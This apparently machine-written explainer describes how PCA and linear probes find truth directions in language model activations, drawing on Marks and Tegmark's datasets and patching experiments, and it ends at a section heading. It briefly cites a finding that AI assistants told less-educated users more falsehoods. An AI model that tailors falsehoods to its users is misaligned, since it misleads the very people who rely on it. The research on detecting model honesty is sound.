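# Truth directions in language models found by PCA on true and false statements

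## How a model's internal states can be tested for a record of truth

A language model computes large arrays of numbers as it predicts the next piece of a text. Since about 2022, researchers have searched these numbers for a record of whether a statement is true. A truth direction is a direction in the space of these numbers along which true and false statements take different values. One of the simplest tools for finding one is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. When researchers apply PCA to the numbers a model computes for simple true and false statements, the statements often fall into two groups, one mostly true and one mostly false, although PCA never receives the labels. Researchers disagree about whether the two groups reflect truth or something that usually goes along with it.

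### From a sentence to a list of numbers

Take the sentence "The city of Paris is in France." A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Suppose each word here is one token and the full stop another, which makes eight. The model looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers of fixed length) for each token and passes the eight vectors through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one token's vector to another's, and a small neural network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms each vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it:

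vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and that output stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

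An activation is the residual stream at one token and one layer. In Llama 2-7B, a fairly small open model that Meta released in 2023, each activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers. The model has 32 layers, so the Paris sentence alone yields 256 activations, 32 for each token.

Most of these vectors cannot record whether the sentence is true, because attention in models of this kind only reaches backwards. The vector over "Paris", for example, cannot contain anything about "France", which comes later. Only the vectors over the last word and the full stop can draw on the whole sentence. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), the source of much of the evidence on this subject, mostly uses the activation over the full stop, at a layer towards the middle of the model. When the study used the last word instead, the largest differences between activations sometimes came from the word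 itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

### Directions, projections and probes

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is an arrow of length one, and the projection of a point onto it measures how far along the arrow the point lies. Multiplying each of the point's coordinates by the arrow's matching coordinate and adding up the products gives the projection.

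Researchers look for directions rather than single coordinates because no coordinate of the residual stream is special. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, treats this hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings and cites many counterexamples. Whether truth has a single direction therefore has to be tested.

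A linear probe turns a direction into a classifier. It computes the projection of an activation onto the direction, adds a constant, and labels the statement true if the result is above zero. Researchers usually fit the direction to labelled examples. Logistic regression adjusts it step by step to reduce the probe's errors; a cruder method subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. Barez and colleagues advise against more complex probes where a simple one will do, because a flexible classifier may compute the answer from other information in the activation. Its success would then show only that truth can be computed from the activation, not that the model had recorded it.

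A probe's accuracy depends on the threshold score above which it labels a statement true. A common measure that doesn't depend on a threshold is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC of 1 means that every true statement scores higher than every false one, and 0 means that the probe separates them perfectly but scores the false ones higher.

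### PCA on six points

Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe PCA as the construction of new, uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance. The table illustrates the procedure with six invented activations of two numbers each. PCA does not use the labels, which are included for the reader.

| Statement | Activation | After centring | Projection onto first component |
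|---|---|---|---|
| True | (7, 6) | (2, 2) | 2.83 |
| True | (8, 5) | (3, 1) | 2.83 |
| True | (6, 7) | (1, 3) | 2.83 |
| False | (3, 2) | (−2, −2) | −2.83 |
| False | (2, 3) | (−3, −1) | −2.83 |
| False | (4, 1) | (−1, −3) | −2.83 |

The first step is to centre the data at zero by subtracting the average of the six points, (5, 4), from each point. The next step is to find the direction of greatest variance, where the variance along a direction is the average of the squared projections onto it. The variance is 4.67 along both the horizontal and vertical axes. It reaches its maximum of 8 along the diagonal that rises to the right, (0.71, 0.71), so that diagonal is the first principal component. The second must be at right angles to it, and the variance there is only 1.33. (In general, the components are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, in order of decreasing eigenvalue.) The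 last step is to project the points, which puts the three true statements on one side of zero and the three false ones on the other.

The arrow (−0.71, −0.71) also gives a variance of exactly 8, because it lies on the same line and variance depends on squared projections. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and software may return either version. In this example, the AUROC is 1 with one sign and 0 with the other. So PCA can sort statements into two groups, but telling which group is the true one requires some outside knowledge, even if it is only the label of one statement.

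If the spread across the rising diagonal is made four times as wide, while each group keeps its position along it, the centred true points become (2, 2), (6, −2) and (−2, 6), and the false ones are their mirror images. The variance across the diagonal rises from 1.33 to 21.33, well above the 8 along it, so the first component now lies along the other diagonal. Projected onto that component, the true statements score 0, 5.66 and −5.66, as do the false ones, and the AUROC is 0.5. A linear probe along the rising diagonal still separates the groups perfectly. The record of truth is as clear as before, but the first component doesn't capture it because the points now vary more in another direction.

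Real activations differ from the toy ones mainly in having more coordinates. Marks and Tegmark plot the top two principal components of activations from the model LLaMA-13B, which have 5,120 coordinates.

### Which truth

In an appendix, Marks and Tegmark define "truth" narrowly as the factual truth or falsehood of a declarative sentence. For example, "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" is true and "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false, no matter who writes them or why.

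Whether a sentence is true is separate from whether it answers a question correctly, follows an instruction or deceives someone. Marks and Tegmark assign no truth value to "What country is Paris in? France", although the answer is right. If a user tells a model to answer incorrectly and it outputs "Paris is in Egypt", the model has followed the instruction but the sentence is false. Marks and Tegmark also set deception aside, giving the example of someone who says "I like that plan" but does not like it. Deception depends on a gap between what speakers say and what they believe, so an honest speaker can still say something false. A direction that separates true sentences from false ones might also pick out wrong answers or lies, but the definition doesn't guarantee this.

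The definition covers simple, uncontroversial truths, which most people also believe. Marks and Tegmark don't try to separate truth from common belief, so a direction they find with such sentences could represent common belief instead.

### Why look inside at all

Asking a model whether a statement is true is easier than examining its internal states, but a model can output a statement that it has the information to reject. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, give some reasons for this. A model produces one token at a time and cannot take a token back. After "Pluto is the", the word "smallest" is plausible, since Pluto was once the smallest planet, but it leaves few true ways to finish the sentence. The version of GPT-4 that they tried in March 2023 went on to call Pluto the smallest dwarf planet, when it is among the largest. A false sentence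 can also be more probable than any single true one when the truth can be worded in many ways, because the wordings split the probability. Finally, models often pick tokens partly at random, so they sometimes pick an unlikely token that makes the statement false.

Marks and Tegmark also cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that AI assistants produced more falsehoods when the prompt included the biography of a less-educated user.

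Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured the gap between the information a model holds internally and what it outputs. They gave three open models about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which label released a record, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They then compared how well the model's own token probabilities and a linear classifier on its internal states ranked right answers above wrong ones. The classifier ranked better in all three models, by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. The comparison is a little uneven, because the classifier was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions, while the token probabilities were used without any such training. Still, the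 classifier could rank answers to new questions only by using information in the model's internal states.

### The first truth classifiers

Azaria and Mitchell ran an early experiment that later work has built on and disputed. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and recorded the activations of two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7B. They trained a classifier on these activations with the correct labels, leaving out one topic each time and testing on it, so that the classifier could not rely on learning facts about the tested topic. At the best of the five layers they tried, average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2. Prompting OPT to judge the sentences, with a few solved examples from the same topic, gave about 54%, barely better than chance. They also shuffled the labels at random and retrained the classifier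 on OPT's activations. It then fitted only 62.5% of its training data, compared with 86.4% with the real labels, so the original classifier was not just memorising.

The classifier was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT had generated, scoring 56% to 64% depending on the layer, and up to 71% after the researchers adjusted the threshold. It was a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe, so its success was not evidence of a single truth direction. Later researchers found that it failed on sentences containing "not". Burns and colleagues had meanwhile proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a single direction without using labels.

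### Readable, prominent, used

Much of the later disagreement comes from running together three claims that need different evidence.

Truth is readable if a probe can recover it from the activations of statements that were not in the probe's training data. Azaria and Mitchell tested this. A high score can still mislead, since the probe may have learned a feature that only correlates with truth in the training sentences. A low score is weak evidence that the information is absent, because the activations may encode it in a form that this probe cannot detect.

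Truth is prominent if it accounts for much of the variation in the activations, so that PCA finds it without labels. Truth can be readable without being prominent, as in the stretched cloud, and this also happens with real data. When Marks and Tegmark ran PCA on a set of statements about companies, the top two components mostly separated the statements by which of three sentence templates they used. To bring out the split between true and false in sets this mixed, they used the components from a cleaner set about cities. Prominence therefore depends partly on which sentences the researcher chose.

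The model uses its record of truth if that record affects its output. Neither a probe nor a PCA plot can establish this. *Representation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes information that a probe can decode from information that later layers can use, and Barez and colleagues add that some decodable information may be left over from earlier processing. To test for use, researchers can remove the part of an activation that lies along the direction, or push the activation further along it, and see whether the output changes accordingly. A change is evidence of causal influence, although the push may have disturbed other features too. If nothing changes, the model may still hold the same information elsewhere.

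## Building sets of true and false statements

PCA can pick out truth only if the statements differ in little else. Marks and Tegmark therefore wrote most of their statements themselves, using one template for each set. They wanted the statements in these "curated" sets to be uncontroversial, unambiguous and simple enough for LLaMA-13B, the model they first studied, to classify as true or false. They also adapted three "uncurated" sets from other researchers' work as harder tests.

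| Set | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| cities | 1,496 | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. (true) |
| sp_en_trans | 354 | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". (false) |
| larger_than | 1,980 | Fifty-eight is larger than sixty-one. (false) |
| smaller_than | 1,980 | Eighty-eight is smaller than ninety-five. (true) |
| neg_cities | 1,496 | The city of Paris is not in France. (false) |
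| neg_sp_en_trans | 354 | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". (true) |
| cities_cities_conj | 1,500 | It is the case both that the city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine and that the city of Baghdad is in China. (false) |
| cities_cities_disj | 1,500 | It is the case either that the city of Baghdad is in China or that the city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. (true) |
| companies_true_false (uncurated) | 1,200 | ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg. (true) |
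| common_claim_true_false (uncurated) | 4,450 | Rabbits can partially digest memories. (false) |
| counterfact_true_false (uncurated) | 31,960 | The official religion of Malacca sultanate is Christianity. (false) |

### Cities, words and numbers

Marks and Tegmark built the cities set from a list of world cities in the GeoNames database. They kept cities with more than 500,000 people in widely recognised countries, and dropped city-states and any city that shared its name with another on the list. Each remaining city appears in two statements, a true one that names its country and a false one that names a different country.

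China has many large cities, so "China" ends many of the true statements. If the wrong countries in the false statements were drawn uniformly from the list of countries, "China" would end few of them, and a probe could score well just by detecting that word. Marks and Tegmark instead drew each wrong country with a probability equal to its share of the true statements. "China" then ends roughly as many false statements as true ones, so the word alone barely helps a probe tell them apart.

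The Spanish set paired half the words with their correct English translations and the other half with random English words from the same list. Marks, who speaks Spanish, then went through the set by hand and deleted words that were ambiguous or had several good translations, because a random "wrong" translation of such a word might have been correct.

The number sets use the numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten. That leaves 45 numbers and 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs, which cover every comparison of two different numbers. The range is narrow for the sake of the plots, because number size dominated the top principal components when the statements included small numbers. Marks and Tegmark found that LLaMA-13B represents the size of numbers along a direction, but on an uneven scale, with one and ten much further apart than fifty and sixty.

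The restriction makes size less prominent, but size still predicts the label. In larger_than, every statement that ends in "fifty-one" is true and every one that ends in "ninety-nine" is false. A rule that answered "true" whenever the last number was below seventy-five would be right about 76% of the time. In smaller_than, the same rule would be wrong about as often, so testing a direction on both sets can show whether it relies on this rule. Such cues are common. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a way to clean other truthfulness benchmarks by finding features of the answer's text that reveal the label and removing the pairs responsible. It removes pairs instead of rewriting them because someone would have to check the truth of any new text.

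### Adding "not", "and" and "or"

In the cities set, a statement is true exactly when the named city is in the named country. A model could represent that association without representing truth, and PCA on this set could not distinguish the two. The negated sets can distinguish them, because "The city of Paris is not in France" contains a matching pair but is false. The idea came from *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), which added "not" to some of Azaria and Mitchell's sentences to test classifiers trained on affirmative ones.

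Joining two statements with "and" raises a problem of balance. If each half were true with probability 1/2, only a quarter of the conjunctions would be true. Discarding false ones until the set balanced would link the two halves: the second half would be true 75% of the time after a true first half, but only 50% of the time after a false one. Marks and Tegmark avoided this by making each half true, independently, with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71. The whole is then true with probability

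1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1/2

and knowing whether one half is true gives no information about the other. A disjunction is false only when both halves are false, so here each half has to be false with probability 1/√2. That makes each half true with probability 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29, and again half of the statements are true.

The two halves of each statement are true or false independently of each other, but the truth of each half is correlated with the truth of the whole statement. A probe that detected only whether the second half was true would label about 79% of either set correctly. On a PCA plot, Marks and Tegmark also noticed an unintended, separate cluster of conjunctions that name the same country twice. Most of these are about China or India, the most frequent countries in the cities set.

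In about 9% of the disjunctions, both halves are true. These are labeled true, although "either ... or" often suggests that only one half is. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) instead gave most of their disjunctions one subject and two possible endings, such as a statement that the city of Korla is in either Azerbaijan or Russia. At most one half can be true, which removes the ambiguity, but the halves are no longer independent because if one is true, the other must be false.

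### The uncurated sets

The company statements come from Azaria and Mitchell. The common claims are sentences that a version of GPT-3 generated and people labelled. Marks and Tegmark kept only those on which the labellers agreed, then removed surplus true ones to balance the set. The statements they kept could still be ambiguous. For example, "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" is labelled true, which is correct in botany but not in cooking. The last and largest set pairs true facts, such as a historical figure's language or a state's religion, with false versions. Many of these facts are obscure, so a model may not have the information to judge them.

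These sets are closer to ordinary text in their variety, but a failure on them is harder to interpret. A direction might fail because it doesn't represent truth, because the model hasn't learned the fact, or because the label is doubtful.

### True text and probable text

Language models are trained to predict text, so a direction that separates true from false statements might instead represent how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of each statement and its log probability, the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the text. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no linear relationship and −1 is a perfect inverse.

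| Set | Correlation of truth with log probability |
|---|---|
| cities | .85 |
| sp_en_trans | .95 |
| neg_cities | −.63 |
| neg_sp_en_trans | −.89 |

In the affirmative sets, therefore, probability distinguishes the statements nearly as well as truth does. The correlations are negative in the other two because "not" reverses a statement's truth but has little effect on a model's predictions for the next word. After "The city of Paris is not in", the word "France" is still more probable than an unrelated country, because Paris and France often occur together, but it makes the statement false. The true statements have to end in something unrelated, like the giraffe in the table of examples. Marks and Tegmark report that LLaMA-13B's top prediction after "China is not a country in" was "Asia".

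A direction that represented only probability would therefore sort statements correctly in the affirmative sets but backwards in the negated ones. The number sets provide another check, because truth and probability are roughly uncorrelated there. For example, LLaMA-13B gave the false statement "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" a higher probability than the true statement "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four".

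Marks and Tegmark also built a set, called "likely", in which probability varies and truth plays no part. They had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 texts of up to 100 tokens each, including the start of a market report on knitted sweaters and a programmer's question about Python 3.7. The last token of each text is either the model's most probable choice or its 100th most probable. A direction fitted to this set serves as a baseline for how well probability alone can classify statements and change a model's output.

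The "likely" baseline is useful, but its texts look nothing like "The city of Paris is in France", and only their final token varies in a controlled way. If a direction from "likely" fails on the cities set, the cause could be the change of style rather than a difference between probability and truth. The negated sets are a cleaner test because their wording nearly matches that of the affirmative sets.

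### What careful writing cannot separate

These methods don't rule out every alternative to truth, and Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the need for reliable labels makes the remaining ones hard to remove. A researcher can't confidently label "France is hexagonal" or "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase", and so has to leave such sentences out. The true sentences that remain are also commonly believed, easy to verify online and acceptable to scientists, so a direction for any of these properties would score about as well on the dataset as a direction for truth. Better dataset construction can rule out some alternatives, as the negated sets rule out "true and contains no negation", but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it can rule out all of them without making the labels unreliable.

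Including common misconceptions would separate truth from popular belief, since most people believe them. But researchers would label them by expert opinion, so the statements labeled true would still be the ones educated people believe.

Mistaken labels also make a truth direction harder to find, because a probe is trained to predict the labels. Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's data include a sentence saying that humans have five senses, a common belief that is not clearly true. When such a sentence is labeled true, a direction for common belief fits the label better than a direction for truth.

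A correct label can also differ from what the model has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The statement is false, but a model has no basis for judging it if the name never appeared in its training data. Using only large cities makes this less likely but doesn't measure how often it happens. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a third label, "neither", for statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Their set of city locations has 876 of these in affirmative form, alongside 1,392 true statements and 1,358 false ones. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) adds statements about places and words from fiction, which probably appeared in a model's training data although the statements have no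 real-world truth value. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) covers five kinds of truth, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses questions of graded difficulty.

### How much the labels shape unlabelled data

The people who built these sets used the labels throughout. Marks and Tegmark needed to know where each city was to write a false statement about it and to match the frequencies of the countries. They chose the range of numbers so that differences in size would not obscure truth on the plots. *Position* (2026), a paper on computer vision, argues that choices like these are a form of human supervision that influences the method through the data, even when nobody supplies a label.

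Balance alone has a large effect. Suppose a share p of the statements is true, and the average true and false activations lie a distance d apart. The gap between the two groups then contributes

p(1 − p)d²

to the variance along the line that joins them. When half the statements are true, this is 0.25d². When 95% are true, it is 0.0475d², less than a fifth as much. The model and its record of truth would be exactly the same, but some other feature could easily become the first principal component.

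The split still reflects something the model represents. PCA never receives the labels, so a balanced set would not fall into true and false groups unless the model represented truth or something correlated with it. But the result only shows that truth, or that correlate, stands out once most other differences between the statements have been removed. It tells us little about how prominent truth is in ordinary text, where, as *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) points out, truth is mixed up with style, topic and how often a phrase occurs. The words around a statement can also affect the split. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), PCA showed no clear true and false groups with a standard question format, and somewhat clearer ones when the prompt described a professor who takes everything literally.

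*Position* proposes judging such methods by whether they state where their human input comes from, and Marks and Tegmark describe their choices in detail. The harder, practical problem is that a truth detector would be most useful for statements that nobody can yet label, and researchers cannot pick out the false ones among these or match their wording to the true ones. Even without labels, they can still pair each statement with its negation, which guarantees that exactly half of the set is true.

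## When the largest variation in the activations is truth

A researcher has to choose which of a model's activations to run PCA on. Marks and Tegmark narrowed the choice with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes.

### Swapping Toronto into the Chicago run

Their prompt ends with a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and the model has to supply the verdict. Two solved examples come first: a statement that Tokyo is in Japan, with the verdict TRUE, and one that Hanoi is in Poland, with the verdict FALSE. A second prompt has "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the final statement true, and is otherwise identical. The experiment has four steps:

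1. Run the model on the Toronto prompt and store the activation at every token and layer.
2. Run it on the Chicago prompt, but at one token and one layer replace the activation with the stored one.
3. Let the rest of the model compute from the altered activation, and record the log probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE.
4. Repeat for every other token and layer.

If the model gives TRUE a probability of 0.1 and FALSE 0.8 on the Chicago prompt, the score is −2.08. A swap that exchanged the two probabilities would raise it to 2.08. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends logarithmic scores like this one because the effects of most swaps add up on that scale. Raw probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold and hide changes elsewhere.

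Swaps at tokens before the city's name do nothing, since the two runs are identical up to that point. In LLaMA-2-13B, the swaps that affect the output fall into three groups. One group is over the city's name, where the activations probably record which city it is. They can't record whether the statement is true, because the model has not yet reached the country. Another group is at the end of the prompt, just before the verdict, where the activations already contain the answer. When Marks and Tegmark applied the model's output step directly to these activations, the top tokens were words like "true" and "TRUE".

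The remaining group of activations is at the statement's last token and the full stop after it. The model has processed the whole statement by then, and swapping these activations changes its verdict, so Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that this group stores whether the statement is true.

The swap's effect could have other explanations, because it replaces all 5,120 numbers at once and so carries over anything else that differs between the two runs, such as the identity of the city or how strongly the city and country go together. The swap also copies only from the true run into the false one, which tests whether an activation is sufficient to produce the TRUE verdict. To test whether it is necessary, a researcher would copy from the false run into the true one.

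### Why the full stop

A full stop has no truth value of its own, but models often use punctuation to collect information about the words before it. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a similar pattern for whether a text is positive or negative. Commas and full stops were sometimes at least as important to the model's output as the phrases before them.

The pattern varies between models, and even between kinds of statement. Marks and Tegmark saw it in the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA-2, but the 70B version showed it for statements about cities and not for Spanish translations. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) tested three models by setting activations to zero one layer at a time, first only at full stops and question marks, then only at all the other tokens. Punctuation was both necessary and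 sufficient for correct answers in five of the 12 layers of GPT-2, a small older model, in one of 24 layers of a DeepSeek model, and in no layers of Gemma. The task was to answer questions about rules given in the prompt, so the result doesn't bear directly on truth directions, but it does suggest that anyone studying a new model should repeat the patching experiment before choosing the full stop as the place to read activations.

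Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to choosing a token position in advance. In "Boston is in the US.", the word "US" determines whether the statement is true, but the model may not carry this information intact to the full stop. Their probe uses every token and learns which ones are informative.

For PCA, though, the full stop has an advantage over the last word because it's the same token in every statement. Its vector is always the same before the first layer, so any later difference between two statements must come from what attention has brought in from earlier tokens. The last word's starting vector depends on the word, which is why statements ending in "China" clustered together when Marks and Tegmark used that position.

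In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) measured how much this matters in six models, using pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". With a full stop, the AUROC before the first layer was 0.500, as it has to be. Without one, it averaged 0.534, although the models had not computed anything yet. A probe free to use the whole activation beat the best single direction by an average of 0.094 in AUROC with the full stop, but by only 0.016 without it. A researcher who used the last word might therefore conclude that truth takes up just one direction in every model, when much of that direction reflects the identity of the word.

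### What the plots show

For the PCA plots, Marks and Tegmark dropped the solved examples and the request for a verdict so that nothing in the text would prompt the model to evaluate whether statements were true. They recorded LLaMA-2-13B's activation over the full stop at layer 15, the last in the group of layers they had identified for that position. They subtracted each set's average from its activations and ran PCA.

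In the curated sets, the true and false statements form separate clouds in the plane of the top two principal components. In the cities set, the first component alone separates them, but the boundary between clouds can also run diagonally, so that separating them takes both components.

Marks and Tegmark also published interactive plots for the older LLaMA-13B, at layer 12, which give some idea of what else the top components pick up. In the larger_than set, the true and false clouds lie side by side, and the position along each cloud reflects the difference between the two numbers. Comparisons such as fifty-one with fifty-two are towards one end, and those such as fifty-one with ninety-nine are towards the other. Marks and Tegmark were surprised that the close comparisons split into true and false as cleanly as the easy ones. The smaller_than set separated less well in two components but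 better in three, and they did not know why.

The split also depends on the layer. In LLaMA-2-13B, the early layers show no useful separation. The true and false clouds then separate rapidly in the early-middle layers and change little until the late-middle ones. In LLaMA-13B, statements joined by "and" separated four layers later than the simple city statements. This would make sense if the model first evaluates each half and then combines the results, but the delay alone doesn't prove it.

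Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, found a similar progression in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The cities set began to split at layer 8, was almost separable by layer 14 and stayed split through layer 32, the last. But they had asked the model to answer "True" or "False" and recorded the activation just before the answer. In the patching experiment, the activations at that position already contained the model's verdict. The model judged about 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under a neutral prompt, so a split by truth and a split by the upcoming answer would look nearly identical.

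The layers needed depend on the kind of statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained a linear probe at every layer of the same model. Probes for simple facts about cities were almost perfect from the early or middle layers. Probes for equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" became accurate only in much later layers, as did probes for statements that require counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. When the list had only two cities, the probes became accurate early, probably because the model can check each city without counting.

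Researchers therefore need a way to choose a layer. Bürger and colleagues used the labels to compute, for each layer, the ratio of the variance between the true and false groups to the variance within them. In LLaMA3-8B the ratio was highest at layer 12 for several sets of statements, so they used that layer. *Testing the Limits* computed the same ratio for a wider range of tasks and found that it peaked at different layers for different tasks.

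### How large the gap has to be

PCA instead depends on how the variance from truth compares with the variance from every other feature. Let δ be the vector from the average false activation to the average true one, with length |δ|, and let p be the share of statements that are true. Suppose for now that all true statements have the same projection onto δ, and that all false statements share another.

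The overall average lies a fraction p of the way from the false group to the true one. After centring, the true statements are therefore at (1 − p)|δ| along the line and the false ones at −p|δ|. Averaging the squared distances from zero gives the formula already used to show the effect of balance:

p × (1 − p)²|δ|² + (1 − p) × p²|δ|² = p(1 − p)|δ|²

Suppose also that the nuisance features vary independently of truth, each along its own direction at right angles to δ and to the others. Truth is then the first principal component only if

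p(1 − p)|δ|² > the variance of every nuisance feature

The gap between the groups is 4 in each of these invented cases:

| Share true | Variance from truth | Largest nuisance variance | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | truth |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 | nuisance |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 2 | nuisance |

A probe trained with labels would separate the groups perfectly in all three cases, but the first principal component does so only in the first. With half the statements true, raising the nuisance variance from 3.9 to 4.1 rotates the first component by 90 degrees, and its AUROC drops from 1 to 0.5. Luo and Durrant (2017), in *Maximum Margin Principal Components*, derive this condition for a simple case in which the two groups are bell-shaped, have the same spread and vary along δ independently of every other direction. They conclude that in this simple case, PCA with only one component does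 either as well as possible or as badly as possible.

Their version also allows for spread within each group. If the variance within the groups along δ is λ, the total along that line is

λ + p(1 − p)|δ|²

A large λ helps to make δ the first component, but it also makes the true and false groups overlap more. If the gap is only 1, half the statements are true, and λ = 9, the total variance along δ is 9.25. This exceeds a nuisance variance of 9, so the first component points exactly along δ. But each group has a standard deviation of 3, and their centres are only 1 apart. If the groups are bell-shaped, they would look like a single cloud, and the AUROC is about 0.59.

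Real nuisance features are unlikely to lie exactly at right angles to δ. Suppose truth contributes a variance of 4, as before, and a nuisance feature also has a variance of 4, along a direction 60 degrees from δ. The first component then lies halfway between the two directions, 30 degrees from each. The groups are 3.46 apart along this component rather than 4, and the nuisance feature gives each group a standard deviation of 1.73. If the nuisance feature is normally distributed, the AUROC is about 0.92. Partial separation like this is probably closer to what happens in a real model.

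The condition accounts for much of Marks and Tegmark's method and results. Their curated sets help meet it by keeping the nuisance variance low and p(1 − p) at its maximum. The condition may also help explain why the split appears so quickly from one layer to the next. With a nuisance variance of 2 and a balanced set, the gap has to exceed 2.83 for truth to be the first component. If the gap grew gradually, from 2.7 in one layer to 3 in the next, the first component would switch abruptly to truth even though the model's representation of truth had barely changed.

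### Clean plots and messy ones

When PCA produces two clouds that match the labels, some feature that differs between true and false statements must vary more than almost anything else in that set. The plot doesn't show which feature this is, because δ, the difference between the two groups' averages, includes everything that differs on average between them.

In the cities set, for instance, truth coincides with the association between city and country. Suppose a model represents truth with a gap of 3 and this association with a gap of 4, along two directions at right angles. Then |δ| is 5, since 3² + 4² = 5², and the variance along δ is 6.25, compared with 2.25 for truth alone. The association makes the split more prominent, but the direction PCA finds lies closer to the association than to truth.

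A plot with no visible split is weaker evidence still, because the split may lie along a component that nobody plotted. *Dimension reduction for model-based clustering* (2015) revisits a 1983 simulation with 15 variables in which a plot of the top two components doesn't show the groups. The groups appear only in a plot of the first component against the last.

*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) reports a similar result in a real model, Gemma 3 4B, which was given coherent statements and contradictory or paradoxical ones. At layer 12, the first component held 92.2% of the variance and correlated almost perfectly with the length of the activation vector (0.99995). After Lee scaled every vector to the same length, the first component's share fell to 26.1%. A linear probe on the same layer could still tell the coherent statements from the rest, with a balanced accuracy (the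 average of its accuracy on each group) of 0.69. Accuracy peaked at 0.79 in layer 18, while controls based on the number of tokens or the words used stayed close to 0.5. The study shows that one irrelevant feature can dominate a PCA plot, though it used only 85 statements and its labels concern coherence rather than truth.

Vector length could also be a problem at the full stop. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Llama-2-7B produces massive activations (a few extremely large values) at the starting token and at the first delimiter in a text, which in a single short statement is usually the full stop. Llama-2-13B produces them only at the starting token. Centring would remove a large value that was the same for every statement, but one that varied by even a small fraction of its size could add a lot of variance.

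The percentage of variance a component explains also depends on whether the activations were averaged before PCA. Bürger and colleagues report that the first component explains about 60% of the variance for affirmative statements, but they first used the labels to average the true statements and the false statements separately within each of six topics, then ran PCA on the resulting twelve points. If a feature unrelated to truth varies independently from statement to statement, averaging 100 statements divides its variance by 100, so a variance of 9 becomes 0.09, while the gap between true and false stays the same. Truth's share of the variance among individual statements could therefore be far smaller than 60%.

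### Borrowing components from the cities set

A direction found in a clean set can separate true from false statements in a set where PCA would fail, because the nuisance variance differs from set to set. Marks and Tegmark centred each of their other sets separately and projected them onto the top two components of the cities set. The first component also separated true from false statements in other sets, including some uncurated ones. For example, the templates that dominate PCA on the company statements had no influence on the direction from cities.

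This is better evidence than a clean plot of each set would be. The direction was fixed in advance, and a feature that only correlates with truth in the cities set would be unlikely to separate true from false statements on quite different subjects. Long and colleagues found a similar contrast between PCA and directions learned from other sets. Their PCA plots of the common claims and the varied facts did not separate true from false statements at any layer, which they attributed to differences in wording and sentence structure. Yet probes they had trained on simpler statements still worked on these sets to some extent.

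Truth directions don't always transfer between datasets. At layer 12 of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separates true from false statements is nearly at right angles to the one that separates their true and false negations. In the same model, though not in the 70B version, larger_than and smaller_than separate along opposite directions, so a direction from one would label the other backwards. The opposition is visible only when the two sets are plotted together. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the most prominent feature in these cases correlates positively with truth in one set and negatively in the other. The size of the last number could be such a feature, since a larger last number makes a larger_than statement more likely to be false and a smaller_than statement more likely to be true.

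## Comparing each statement with its opposite

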